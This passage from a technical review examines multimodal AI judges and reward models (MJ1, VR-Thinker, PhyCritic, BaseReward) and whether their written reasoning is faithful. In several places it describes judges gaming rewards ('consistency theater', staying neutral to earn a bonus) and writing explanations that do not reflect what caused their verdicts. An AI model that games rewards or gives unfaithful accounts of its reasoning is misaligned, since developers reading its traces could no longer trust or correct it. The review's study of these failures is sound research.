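Kumar and colleagues also argue that the swap favours traces grounded in the images, because made-up observations would lead to arbitrary verdicts that don't reverse. This argument is weakened by the fact that the test reuses the same trace with the labels swapped. If MJ1 falsely writes that the Q2 bar stands at 60 and that Response 2's claims are therefore correct, the swap relabels the false observation and verification with the rest of the trace. The relabelled trace supports the same response under its new label, so the preference reverses and the trace earns the consistency reward. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) also point out in *A Low Grounding Score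 Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that the swap doesn't change which claims are true of the image.

The correctness reward discourages made-up observations more strongly, because they lead to the wrong verdict about half the time when the text gives no clue to the better response. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the training data includes enough pairs that can't be judged without the image. They also concede that a model could in principle learn "consistency theater", writing coherent text that ignores the image and still passes the swap test. They think this is unlikely because the model has to write its observations first, but it could still invent them.

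The plain sum may also reward a wrong preference as much as a correct one. If any reversal counts, as the description suggests, a wrong preference that reverses scores 1.2 with perfect formatting, the same as a correct preference that doesn't reverse. R1-Reward avoids rewarding consistent errors by multiplying its consistency term by the result reward.

### Real, shuffled and blank images

To test whether consistency reflects the images, Kumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the chain prompt with the correct images, images from other examples, or a blank grey square. Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with the blank square and lowest with the wrong images. Accuracy fell close to chance in both altered conditions. They suggest that a model without an image invents observations that may happen to fit the responses, while a model with the wrong image describes it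 accurately, and the description then doesn't match the claims in the responses.

The result shows that the model uses the images to some extent, but half of the test comes from image editing, where the responses are themselves images. Replacing them removes most of what the judge has to compare, so near-chance accuracy is unsurprising there. The published results don't report editing and reasoning separately. The test also leaves out the trained model, so it can't show whether training made MJ1 rely more on the images.

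Blank-image tests can also mislead because a judge may be reacting only to the absence of an image. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit of nine judges, the four proprietary ones changed their verdicts on 77% of examples when the image was blank and 57% when it was the wrong image. For four open general-purpose models, the figures were 24% and 41%.

Khanbayov and Kurban also edited images so that a false claim became true, then checked whether the verdict followed. On their two main datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits whose subject it could otherwise read. The judge may have missed the other edits, so this doesn't prove that it ignores images. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision always preferred the correct trace to one with an injected visual error, but its verdict never followed an image edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend also comparing a correct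 trace with a corrupted one on the original image. They did not audit MJ1.

MJ1 scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 58.5% for the model it was trained from. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It scored 0.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within sampling error, and Gemini scored higher on two of the four tasks. MJ1 scored lowest, at 73.5%, on interleaved text and images, the only task for which it had no dedicated training data.

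The paper contains no ablation of the separate reward terms on the trained model, and no version trained on the same pairs without the observation and verification stages. The 18.5-point gain therefore combines the effects of the data, the cold start, the reasoning chain and the rewards. It shows that the full method works, but not how much of the improvement comes from keeping the reasoning tied to the images.

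### VR-Thinker: calling up frames during the trace

Video makes the problem harder because a judge usually receives only a few frames from each clip. If a hand passes through a cup between two sampled frames, reasoning about those frames won't reveal it. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets a 7-billion-parameter judge of generated videos request more frames while it reasons.

VR-Thinker begins with eight frames, four from each video. It writes a short summary of them, called a snapshot, and then its reasoning. If it can't decide, it gives a provisional answer with a confidence level and requests more frames by number. A program adds those frames near the end of the input, close to where the model will write its next verdict, and the model writes another round.

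Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so requesting more frames could quickly fill the model's context. VR-Thinker therefore keeps retrieved frames for only one round by default and relies on the snapshot afterwards. If it requests eight frames per round, it holds about 16 frames at a time, or 8,000 tokens, regardless of the number of rounds. Without this limit, five requests would bring the total to 48 frames and 24,000 tokens. However, an error in a snapshot remains after the frames the model could have used to correct it are gone.

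Training has three stages:

1. The cold start uses about 1,200 traces from GPT-4o. The researchers kept only traces with the right format and correct verdicts both overall and on each of three dimensions: match with the prompt, visual quality and motion.
2. For rejection sampling, the model writes several traces for each of many more pairs, and the same filters decide which ones it trains on.
3. GRPO then rewards format and accuracy, with half of the accuracy reward for the overall verdict and half for the three dimensions.

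GRPO also includes two rewards meant to encourage useful requests for frames. One is 0.2 times the total improvement in accuracy from each provisional answer to the next. The intermediate changes cancel out, leaving 0.2 times the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last. A judge that starts wrong and ends right gets a bonus of 0.2, while one that is right throughout gets no bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that at higher weights the model learned to stay neutral at first to get a larger bonus.

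The other reward applies when fewer than 20% of the traces for a pair request frames. If only one trace in eight requests them, that trace receives 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.125), or about 0.04. If two or more do, none receives the reward. This keeps the model from abandoning the tool but doesn't reward endless requests.

Neither reward checks that the model uses the new frames well. A template that the researchers gave GPT-4o for writing the cold-start traces shows the risk. It compares two videos of an orangutan with her baby and requests eight more frames. The next snapshot repeats the previous one word for word and adds nothing from the new frames, but the verdicts on visual quality and motion change.

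The table gives accuracy in percent on three video test sets, leaving out ties. The last two columns cover only the longest 10% of videos.

| Test set | VR-Thinker | UnifiedReward-Think | VR-Thinker, long videos | UnifiedReward-Think, long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 80.5 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| GenAI-Bench | 82.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 76.4 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 75.6 | 71.9 | 74.8 | 69.6 |

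VR-Thinker's scores fall to 71.8%, 68.7% and 67.3% when ties are included. Its lead over UnifiedReward-Think is larger on long videos, which is consistent with the extra frames helping. Replacing the frames it requested with random ones from the same videos also lowered accuracy, so the choice of frames matters.

VR-Thinker's overall lead is less certain. UnifiedReward-Think scored 82.3% on the GenAI-Bench videos in its own paper, the same as VR-Thinker. VR-Thinker has an advantage on the other two test sets because its training data includes preference pairs from the same projects. A useful control would be a judge trained on the same data that receives 16 frames at the start and can't request more. Comparing it with VR-Thinker would separate the benefit of choosing frames during reasoning from the benefit of having more of them.

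### PhyCritic: answering before judging

Even a judge that reads the image correctly may not use that information in its verdict. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers with copies that got a visual detail wrong, and separately asked the judge about that detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misranked 30.5% of the pairs. In more than half of those (16.4% of all pairs), it answered the direct question correctly.

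*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by answering the question itself before judging the responses. It was built to evaluate answers about robots, driving and other physical tasks. In one example, a video shows someone cooking vegetables, and the question is what the next step should be. PhyCritic reasons that the tray is in the oven and the door is closed, so the next step is to press the start button. It then compares the two responses with its own answer and rejects the one that says to push the tray further in.

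Training starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses GRPO in two stages. For the first 80 steps, the model only answers physical questions and earns a reward when it is right. For the next 300 steps it answers and then judges, using 3,258 preference pairs. The reward is

reward = 0.7 × verdict + 0.2 × own answer + 0.1 × format,

where each term is 1 if correct (format can also earn half credit). With correct formatting, a right verdict after a wrong answer earns 0.8, and a wrong verdict after a right answer earns 0.3.

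On PhyCritic-Bench, a set of 225 pairs that the researchers built for physical tasks, accuracy rose from 51.6% for the starting model to 68.0%. GPT-4o scored 64.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.2%. Accuracy rose less on general images, from 53.2% to 57.3% on VL-RewardBench and from 64.0% to 65.9% on Multimodal RewardBench.

Xiong and colleagues did test the answering step separately, as this table of accuracy in percent shows.

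| Version | PhyCritic-Bench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full PhyCritic | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first, but with no reward for its answer | 65.8 | 56.5 |
| Judges without answering first | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| Full method, without the criteria in the prompt | 63.9 | 55.1 |

A version that judged without answering the question first scored 3.6 points lower on PhyCritic-Bench, a difference of eight pairs. It still gained 12.8 points over the starting model, compared with 16.4 for the full version, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training. Removing the written criteria lowered the score slightly more than removing the answering step.

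Even the 3.6 points are uncertain, because the researchers chose the weight on the model's own answer using the same benchmarks they used to report results. This tends to favour the full version in the ablation. They chose 0.2 because it gave the best balance on those benchmarks. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4, accuracy on PhyCritic-Bench fell to between 65.3% and 66.2%.

PhyCritic-Bench also suits this design because each pair contains one correct and one incorrect final answer. A judge that solves the problem can usually pick the better response by comparing final answers with its own, but a judge that misreads the image may pick the wrong one. Xiong and colleagues found that PhyCritic's verdicts depended strongly on whether its own answer was right, and that the second stage of training strengthened this dependence.

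Open-ended questions are harder to handle this way because the reward needs a known correct answer, and a judge's own answer may omit details that a good response includes. When Zou and colleagues had untrained judges answer first, accuracy changed by −2.9 to +1.9 points. Some judges rejected correct details because their own answers didn't mention them.

Park and colleagues trained the judge without requiring it to write its own answer. They took correct responses and had a model alter a visual detail in each, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. A third version also had faulty reasoning. They used GRPO to reward the judge for ranking the correct response first, the one with only a visual error second and the one with both errors last. Because the first two responses read equally well, the judge has to use the image to tell them apart. On their test of visual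 errors, this training cut the error rate of an existing 7-billion-parameter judge, Flex-Judge, from 23.5% to 14.3%. The share of pairs that it misranked despite answering the direct question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%.

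## Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

Training of this kind can make verdicts more accurate, but a developer who reads a judge's traces also wants to know whether the reasoning is correct and whether the judge relied on it. A trace can agree with its verdict without describing the image accurately or having produced the verdict, and the developer may not be able to tell this from the text alone.

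### Agreement, truth and cause

A trace agrees with its verdict if the verdict follows from it. Suppose a chart's Q2 bar stands at 55, but a judge writes "The Q2 bar stands at 60, as Response 2 says, so Response 2 is better" and outputs "2". The verdict follows from the trace, even though the trace misreads the chart. R1-Reward's consistency check and UnifiedReward-Think's dimension scores are both meant to promote agreement. The swap test that Kumar and colleagues used for MJ1 also mostly checks agreement, since a trace with a false observation can still pass it.

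A trace is true of the image if its claims about the image are correct, as in "The Q2 bar stands at 55, so the rise is 15." Checking those claims requires the chart as well as the text.

A trace produced the verdict if a different trace would have led the same judge to a different verdict. Suppose a judge that always picks the shorter answer picks Response 1 and reads the Q2 bar correctly in its trace. The trace is true and agrees with the verdict, but the judge would have picked Response 1 whatever it wrote. Readers can't detect this from the trace alone. They need an experiment, such as changing 55 to 60 in the trace and checking whether the verdict changes.

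A judge's written reasoning can also agree with its verdict without being true or affecting the verdict. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer could invent a value of 60 for the Q2 bar to justify choosing Response 2, and its reasoning would still pass a consistency check.

A model can describe an image at length and still base its verdict on the accompanying text. To check for this, *MM-SCALE* (2026), a test of moral judgments about images, has a second model read each reasoning trace and decide whether the verdict would plausibly change without the image. This identifies the reason stated in the trace, which may differ from what actually caused the verdict.

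### Right verdicts with flawed reasoning

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often text judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

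These rates depend on comparing each critique with one written by a person. A critique counts as flawed if it makes false claims, or if it dwells on minor points and misses the main fault. A valid critique that differs from the human one might also count as flawed. Even so, on 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% to 94% of the time when it compared them with human critiques, but only 73% of the time when asked directly whether they were correct.

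*Journey Before Destination* (2025) found only a weak link between whether a model's reasoning steps describe the image accurately and whether its final answer is right. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a way to check the rationales of models that judge whether an image and its text are harmful. The method splits each rationale into individual visual claims and uses a verifier to compare them with the image. It also looks for rationales that describe the image correctly but give the wrong reason for the verdict.

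### How a plausible explanation changes the verdict

Judges also read reasoning written by others, because many answers come with an explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called JUPE to test how these explanations affect judges.

The study's main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucination. GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. The researchers kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation attached to the answer. Fourteen judges rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without seeing a reference answer. Either of the two "correct" ratings counted as acceptance.

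Some explanations were plain justifications of 80 to 100 words. Others were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written along with its answer, or versions of that reasoning rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The controls were reasoning from a different question and generic text that fits any question. The table shows average acceptance in percent.

| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
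|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Plain justification | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| Persuasive argument | 70.1 | 87.4 |
| Generic text | 54.5 | 74.9 |
| Reasoning from another question | 25.5 | 46.0 |

Adding a plain justification raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and deliberate persuasion had no larger effect. A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had rated "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted only 10% when they came with generic text, so the effect depends partly on the explanation's content.

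Acceptance of correct answers rose by almost as much, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(w) − z(r) and c = ½[z(w) + z(r)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before, but they needed less to accept an answer.

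This affects a reward model most when only some responses include explanations. If both responses to the chart question include one, the extra leniency may largely cancel out. But if the correct answer, "15 units", has no explanation and the wrong answer, "10 units", comes with a confident account of the bars, the wrong answer gains an advantage. JUPE grades one answer at a time, so it doesn't measure this effect on pairs.

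Explanations raised the eight open models' acceptance of wrong answers by about 20 percentage points on average, and a plain justification raised Qwen3-VL-2B's by almost 40. Acceptance rose by 4 to 13 points in four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became slightly more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. On that set, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 42.5% with a plain justification to 49.7% when a red box marked the object named in the answer, which is a real object even when the answer is wrong.

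Judges were also misled on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own but accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers, and 23% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. This resembles what Park and colleagues call response-anchored judgment, where a judge reads the image correctly but still bases its verdict on the response's text.

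### Reasoning first, and other defences

Cai and colleagues had six of the open models reason step by step before rating answers from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 100 (definitely correct). Without this reasoning, adding a plain justification to wrong answers had raised their average rating from 55.5 to 69.6. When the models reasoned first, the justification raised it from 61.9 to 73.4. This increase was slightly smaller, but the models rated wrong answers higher both with and without the justification. On a scale from 0 to 3, the results were mixed.

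This is weak evidence about trained reasoning judges such as R1-Reward, because these six models reasoned only in response to a prompt. The main test ran the proprietary models at their lowest reasoning setting, so JUPE doesn't show how well they resist when they reason at length.

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the prompt of ten judges that saw persuasive explanations.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
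|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown, no added instruction | 40.2 | 22.5 |
| Explanation shown, no added instruction | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 |

None of the instructions brought rejection of wrong answers back to 40.2%. Asking for caution worked best on average, but about three quarters of that gain came from two of the ten judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. The instruction to work out an answer first is a limited test of PhyCritic's approach, because judges were also told to output only their final choice and so could not write their own answer down.

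### Explanations that follow the verdict

A judge's explanation can also mislead by giving reasons that played no part in its choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, using five open text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare two summaries of a document. They kept the summaries the same and changed the labels indicating whether a language model or an older extraction method had written each one. They hid the labels, showed true ones, swapped them, or used credible-looking badges that carried no information. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little real difference between them.

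In one test, the judge gave a verdict with swapped labels and was then shown the true ones. With the ordinary prompt, judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations written with and without labels. By their formula, 0.75 would mean a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same pair. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

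The study does not report how often a judge's verdict is fixed before its reasoning begins. With the ordinary prompt, the output format puts the verdict first, as in LLaVA-Critic's comparisons, so the explanation always comes after the verdict is fixed.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a protocol in which the judge first writes notes that quote its evidence, can't edit them afterwards, and scores the summaries from those notes alone. Verdict changes fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of that drop may come from ties, because a judge that calls a tie has no preference that a label could reverse. Judges called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs ties under this protocol, and almost none under the ordinary prompt. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

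Even when a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning may not determine the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examined text models that answer questions. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards a different answer, the model changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match. That reasoning could have false premises, a conclusion that didn't follow, or both.

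Larger judges respond to irrelevant labels too. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured responses labelled as new or as written by an expert, without acknowledging the labels' influence.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that reinforcement learning often doesn't solve this problem, even though traces that help the model reach the right answer should earn more reward. They trained small text models on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems, rewarding only the final answer.

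To measure causal importance, they cut each trace off after k tokens and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its original answer at that point and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Suppose a judge gives "1" a probability of 0.98 after its full trace. If the probability was already 0.95 before the trace began, the divergence at that point is only about 0.003. If it was 0.50 until the judge read the Q2 bar, each earlier cut contributes about 0.18.

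The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace. The researchers removed any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, then gave it to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. A trace can pass with some steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

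For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning was about as accurate as the one trained to reason. Both measures improved reliably only when accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

On eight tasks with poor reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Afterward, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces without lowering accuracy.

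### Whether the text results carry over

Both studies used text models, and Yu and colleagues trained models that solved problems rather than judged responses. The results on labels would carry over only if a multimodal judge responded to a cue that its trace doesn't mention. Position bias makes this likely, but a test would have to change the cue while keeping the image and responses fixed, then compare the traces.

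The results on rewards would carry over to a judge that can reach most of its verdicts without its trace. UnifiedReward-Think seems to be such a judge, since it is almost as accurate without its trace, although some individual verdicts may change. The numbers don't carry over, because a judge that starts from an even guess between two responses can score at most about 0.22 on causal importance (with natural logarithms), while the limit for a task with many possible answers is 0.69.

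Multimodal judges may also have some protection, because most get a cold start on thousands of traces before reinforcement learning. But those traces usually include the verdict, whereas Yu and colleagues left out the final answer so that the model would learn only the reasoning.

The closest multimodal evidence is *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), which studied models that had learned through reinforcement learning to mix visual evidence into their written reasoning. Altering the visual evidence barely changed their answers, while altering the text changed them considerably. In such models, the written reasoning can determine the answer even when it describes the image incorrectly.

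Several newer methods for text judges reward the reasoning as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues give a right verdict a bonus if its critique resembles a human one. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the verdict reward by the critique reward, so a right verdict with poor reasons gets little reward. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores rationales without needing human critiques, based on whether their claims are valid, whether they cover the important differences and whether they support the verdict. It then trains the judge to prefer the better of two rationales, even when both verdicts are right. The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, a text test set, compared with 73.5% after training on the same data with verdicts alone. These methods improve the judge's written reasoning, but none tests whether that reasoning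 caused the verdict.

### What a human reader can check

Developers often value critiques because people can read them, and in that sense a critique is more interpretable than a number. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviewed studies that credit judges' explanations with improving transparency and found that none had examined whether the explanations reflect how the judge decided.

Without access to the model, a reader can check whether the critique supports the verdict. The reader can also compare the critique with the chart to confirm that the Q2 bar stands at 55, and with the responses to find errors the critique doesn't mention. These checks help find bad labels and recurring mistakes, but correcting a false sentence in the critique may not correct the verdict.

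A fluent but false critique may also make readers less careful. It draws their attention to the points it discusses and gives them a reason to agree, much as the explanations in JUPE did for the judges. The risk is probably greatest when the input is hard to check, such as a long video or a medical scan.

There is little evidence on human readers. Four people rated a sample of JUPE's explanations, and the plausible ones averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 1.9 for the controls. The raters knew to ignore whether the answer was correct, so their ratings don't show whether the explanations would have misled them. A direct test would show people a judge's wrong verdicts with and without the critique and count how many errors they catch. Nobody appears to have published such a test for multimodal judges.

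## What the written text adds over a bare verdict

A judge's trace may not show how it reached its verdict, but writing the trace could still make the verdict more accurate. A fair test would compare two judges that differ only in whether they write a trace before giving a verdict. Such pairs are rare because developers who add a reasoning trace usually also change the training data, the starting model or the training method.

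The BaseReward study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. It compared the main designs using one starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and one dataset, the roughly 200,000 preference pairs collected for R1-Reward. GPT-4o wrote the example critiques or traces for designs that needed them for training.

### The same pairs, with and without text

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first seven tasks are from Multimodal RewardBench and the next three from VL-RewardBench. The last row averages the scores on the two test sets, using macro accuracy for VL-RewardBench.

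| Task | Scalar | Critique-then-score | Direct verdict | Reasoning, supervised only | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.1 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 |
| Preference | 62.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 83.1 |
| Coding | 49.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
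| Safety and bias | 42.9 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 |
| Short visual questions | 84.3 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| General | 79.8 | 65.3 | 77.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Hallucination | 78.4 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning | 68.6 | 56.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Average of the two test sets | 70.0 | 63.3 | 71.2 | 68.3 | 76.8 |

These figures correct two errors in the published table. The table lists an average of 60.4 for the critique-then-score model, but the model's scores on the two test sets, 63.9 and 62.8, average about 63.3. The table also swaps the general and reasoning scores for each of the two reasoning judges. Apart from the swap, these scores match, to rounding, those Zhang and colleagues reported in the R1-Reward paper, so the later study probably reused them instead of training the judges again.

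With supervised training alone, the direct-verdict judge scored 2.9 points higher on average than the reasoning judge. Reinforcement learning then raised the reasoning judge's score by 8.5 points, putting it well ahead.

The two test sets give opposite results, though. On VL-RewardBench, the direct-verdict judge scored 73.1% and the supervised reasoning judge 64.1%. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning judge's score to 71.4%, still below the direct-verdict judge and the scalar model (75.6%). The reasoning judge's lead comes entirely from Multimodal RewardBench, where it scored 82.2%, compared with 69.3% for the direct-verdict judge and 64.5% for the scalar model.

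The supervised reasoning judge may have done worse than the direct-verdict judge on VL-RewardBench because it was trained to copy GPT-4o's traces. It ended up about as accurate as GPT-4o on that benchmark. The direct-verdict judge trained on the labels themselves, about half of which came from people.

The critique-then-score model did worst of the trained models. Zhang and colleagues blame the critiques and write that the original MM-RLHF model did slightly better because its critiques came from human annotators. The original did score higher on Multimodal RewardBench, with 67.1% against 63.9% for the retrained version. On VL-RewardBench its macro accuracy was much lower, at 51.0% against 62.8%, though it also started from an older model and had less data.

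### The missing control

The finished reasoning judge scored 5.6 points higher than the direct-verdict judge, but it both wrote reasoning traces and trained on a set of hard pairs five more times. The study has no direct-verdict judge trained by reinforcement learning, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

For a judge that outputs a single label, reinforcement learning is similar to supervised training. Let p be the probability the judge gives the correct label. Supervised training raises that label's internal score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 raises it, on average, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), before any scaling of the advantage. If p is 0.2, the two amounts are 0.8 and 0.16. If p is 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.09. Both methods use the same label, but reinforcement learning makes much smaller updates on pairs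 that the judge gets confidently wrong.

A judge that writes reasoning traces has more to gain from training than one that outputs only a label. It can try several ways of comparing the responses, and training reinforces the ones that end in the right label.

A simple control would therefore be to train the direct-verdict judge for five more supervised passes over the same hard pairs. If it gained 5 points or more, the traces would have added little. UnifiedReward-Think loses less than a point when it skips its trace, which suggests that much of the gain might remain without any text. The direct-verdict judge might also overfit, since a one-token answer is easy to memorise.

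### Where the gains fall

Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning judge beat the scalar model by 53 points on safety, 8 on coding, and about 2 on correctness and preference. The scalar model led on the other six tasks, by margins ranging from half a point on short visual questions to 20 points on general ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that scalar models are as good or better on general, hallucination and visual questions, which fits the reasoning judge's results before reinforcement learning fairly well. After reinforcement learning, the scalar model led on only two of the ten tasks, the general and reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench.

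The safety result has little to do with the written text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.6% on safety without any training when it only named the better response, and it still scored 75.3% after supervised training. The scalar model scored 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Its new reward head had to learn which responses are unsafe from the training pairs, and only about 10,000 of the 200,000 pairs came from a safety category.

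Zhang and colleagues argue that generative judges do well on safety and coding because of knowledge they already have, and that a scalar model could catch up with the right data. Their experiments with other datasets support this for safety, where scalar models scored 97.7% when trained only on MMPR, a multimodal set of two million pairs, and 94.7% when trained only on Tulu-3, a text-only set of 65,000 pairs.

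Scalar models can also close the gap on hallucination through their training data. R1-Reward reached 85.7% on these pairs with traces and reinforcement learning. A scalar model trained on the 83,000 pairs of RLAIF-V reached 92.4%, and one trained on MMPR reached 95.5%.

The results differ for coding, where no dataset in the study raised a scalar model's score above 57.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Training on supervised traces gave 57.4%, and the untrained model did slightly better than both, at 59.6%. Only reinforcement learning produced a large gain, to 79.6%. Since none of the datasets focuses on code that produces images, a scalar model might still improve with suitable pairs, but nobody has shown this. For now, the coding result is the study's best evidence that reasoning adds something labels alone don't.

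### A scalar baseline that moved by 20 points

The R1-Reward paper also compares models on the same data, with a very different result. Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar model with a two-layer reward head on the same 200,000 pairs, starting from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and reported an overall accuracy of 56.41% on VL-RewardBench. The tuned scalar model in the BaseReward study, which also has Yi-Fan Zhang as first author, reached 76.5%.

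| Model trained on the 200,000 pairs | R1-Reward paper, macro | BaseReward study, macro |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 53.8 | 75.6 |
| Critique-then-score | 60.9 | 62.8 |

The R1-Reward paper doesn't list macro accuracies for these two models, but they can be calculated from its category scores. (Those scores don't match the 56.41% either, since their average weighted by the number of pairs is about 54%.) The two papers' critique-then-score results agree to within 2 points, but their scalar results differ by 22. As a result, writing a critique appears to add 7 points in one paper and subtract 13 in the other.

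The reward head explains at most some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues tried seven heads with one to five layers and different activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers). Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 69.1% to 76.5%, so even the worst head scored almost 13 points higher than the scalar model in the R1-Reward paper. The difference probably comes from training settings such as the learning rate, but neither paper describes its scalar model in enough detail to confirm this.

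Differences between the heads also look partly random. With the same activation function, two layers gave 76.5%, three gave 71.4%, four gave 69.1% and five gave 73.5%. There is no obvious reason for five layers to beat four by 4 points. The researchers picked the best of the seven heads on the benchmarks themselves, which inflates the winner's score. In the comparison of designs, the scalar model's macro accuracy of 75.6% matches this tuned head, not the plain one-layer head, which got 70.3%. The scalar model therefore seems to have benefited from a search that the other designs didn't get. With the one-layer head, it would have scored slightly below R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench instead of 4 points above it.

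A weak baseline can make written text look more valuable than it is. The R1-Reward paper's scalar model trailed R1-Reward by almost 30 points on hallucination pairs, but a better-trained scalar model gets 78% to 80% from the same data, which removes most of that gap.

The same doubt applies to the MM-RLHF ablation, in which critiques added 10 points over a scalar version. In the BaseReward study, even the one-layer scalar model scored 87.1% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with an Acc+ of 71.1%, compared with 85% and 67% for the finished MM-RLHF model in its own ablation. The newer starting model may well explain the higher scores, but they show that a scalar model can do very well on that test without writing anything.

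### BaseReward itself

Zhang and colleagues found that a scalar model could compete, so they built BaseReward as one. They put a two-layer reward head on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained the model on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets, some with images and some with text only. They used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Adding a penalty to keep scores near zero had lowered accuracy, and dividing scores by the logarithm of response length had made no improvement.

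| Test set and measure | BaseReward | BaseReward, two models averaged | R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 82.16 | 84.41 | 71.92 |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 80.85 | 82.91 | 71.44 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc | 91.76 | 92.94 | 80.59 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Acc+ | 80.43 | 80.43 | 54.35 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.8 | 73.6 | 82.2 |

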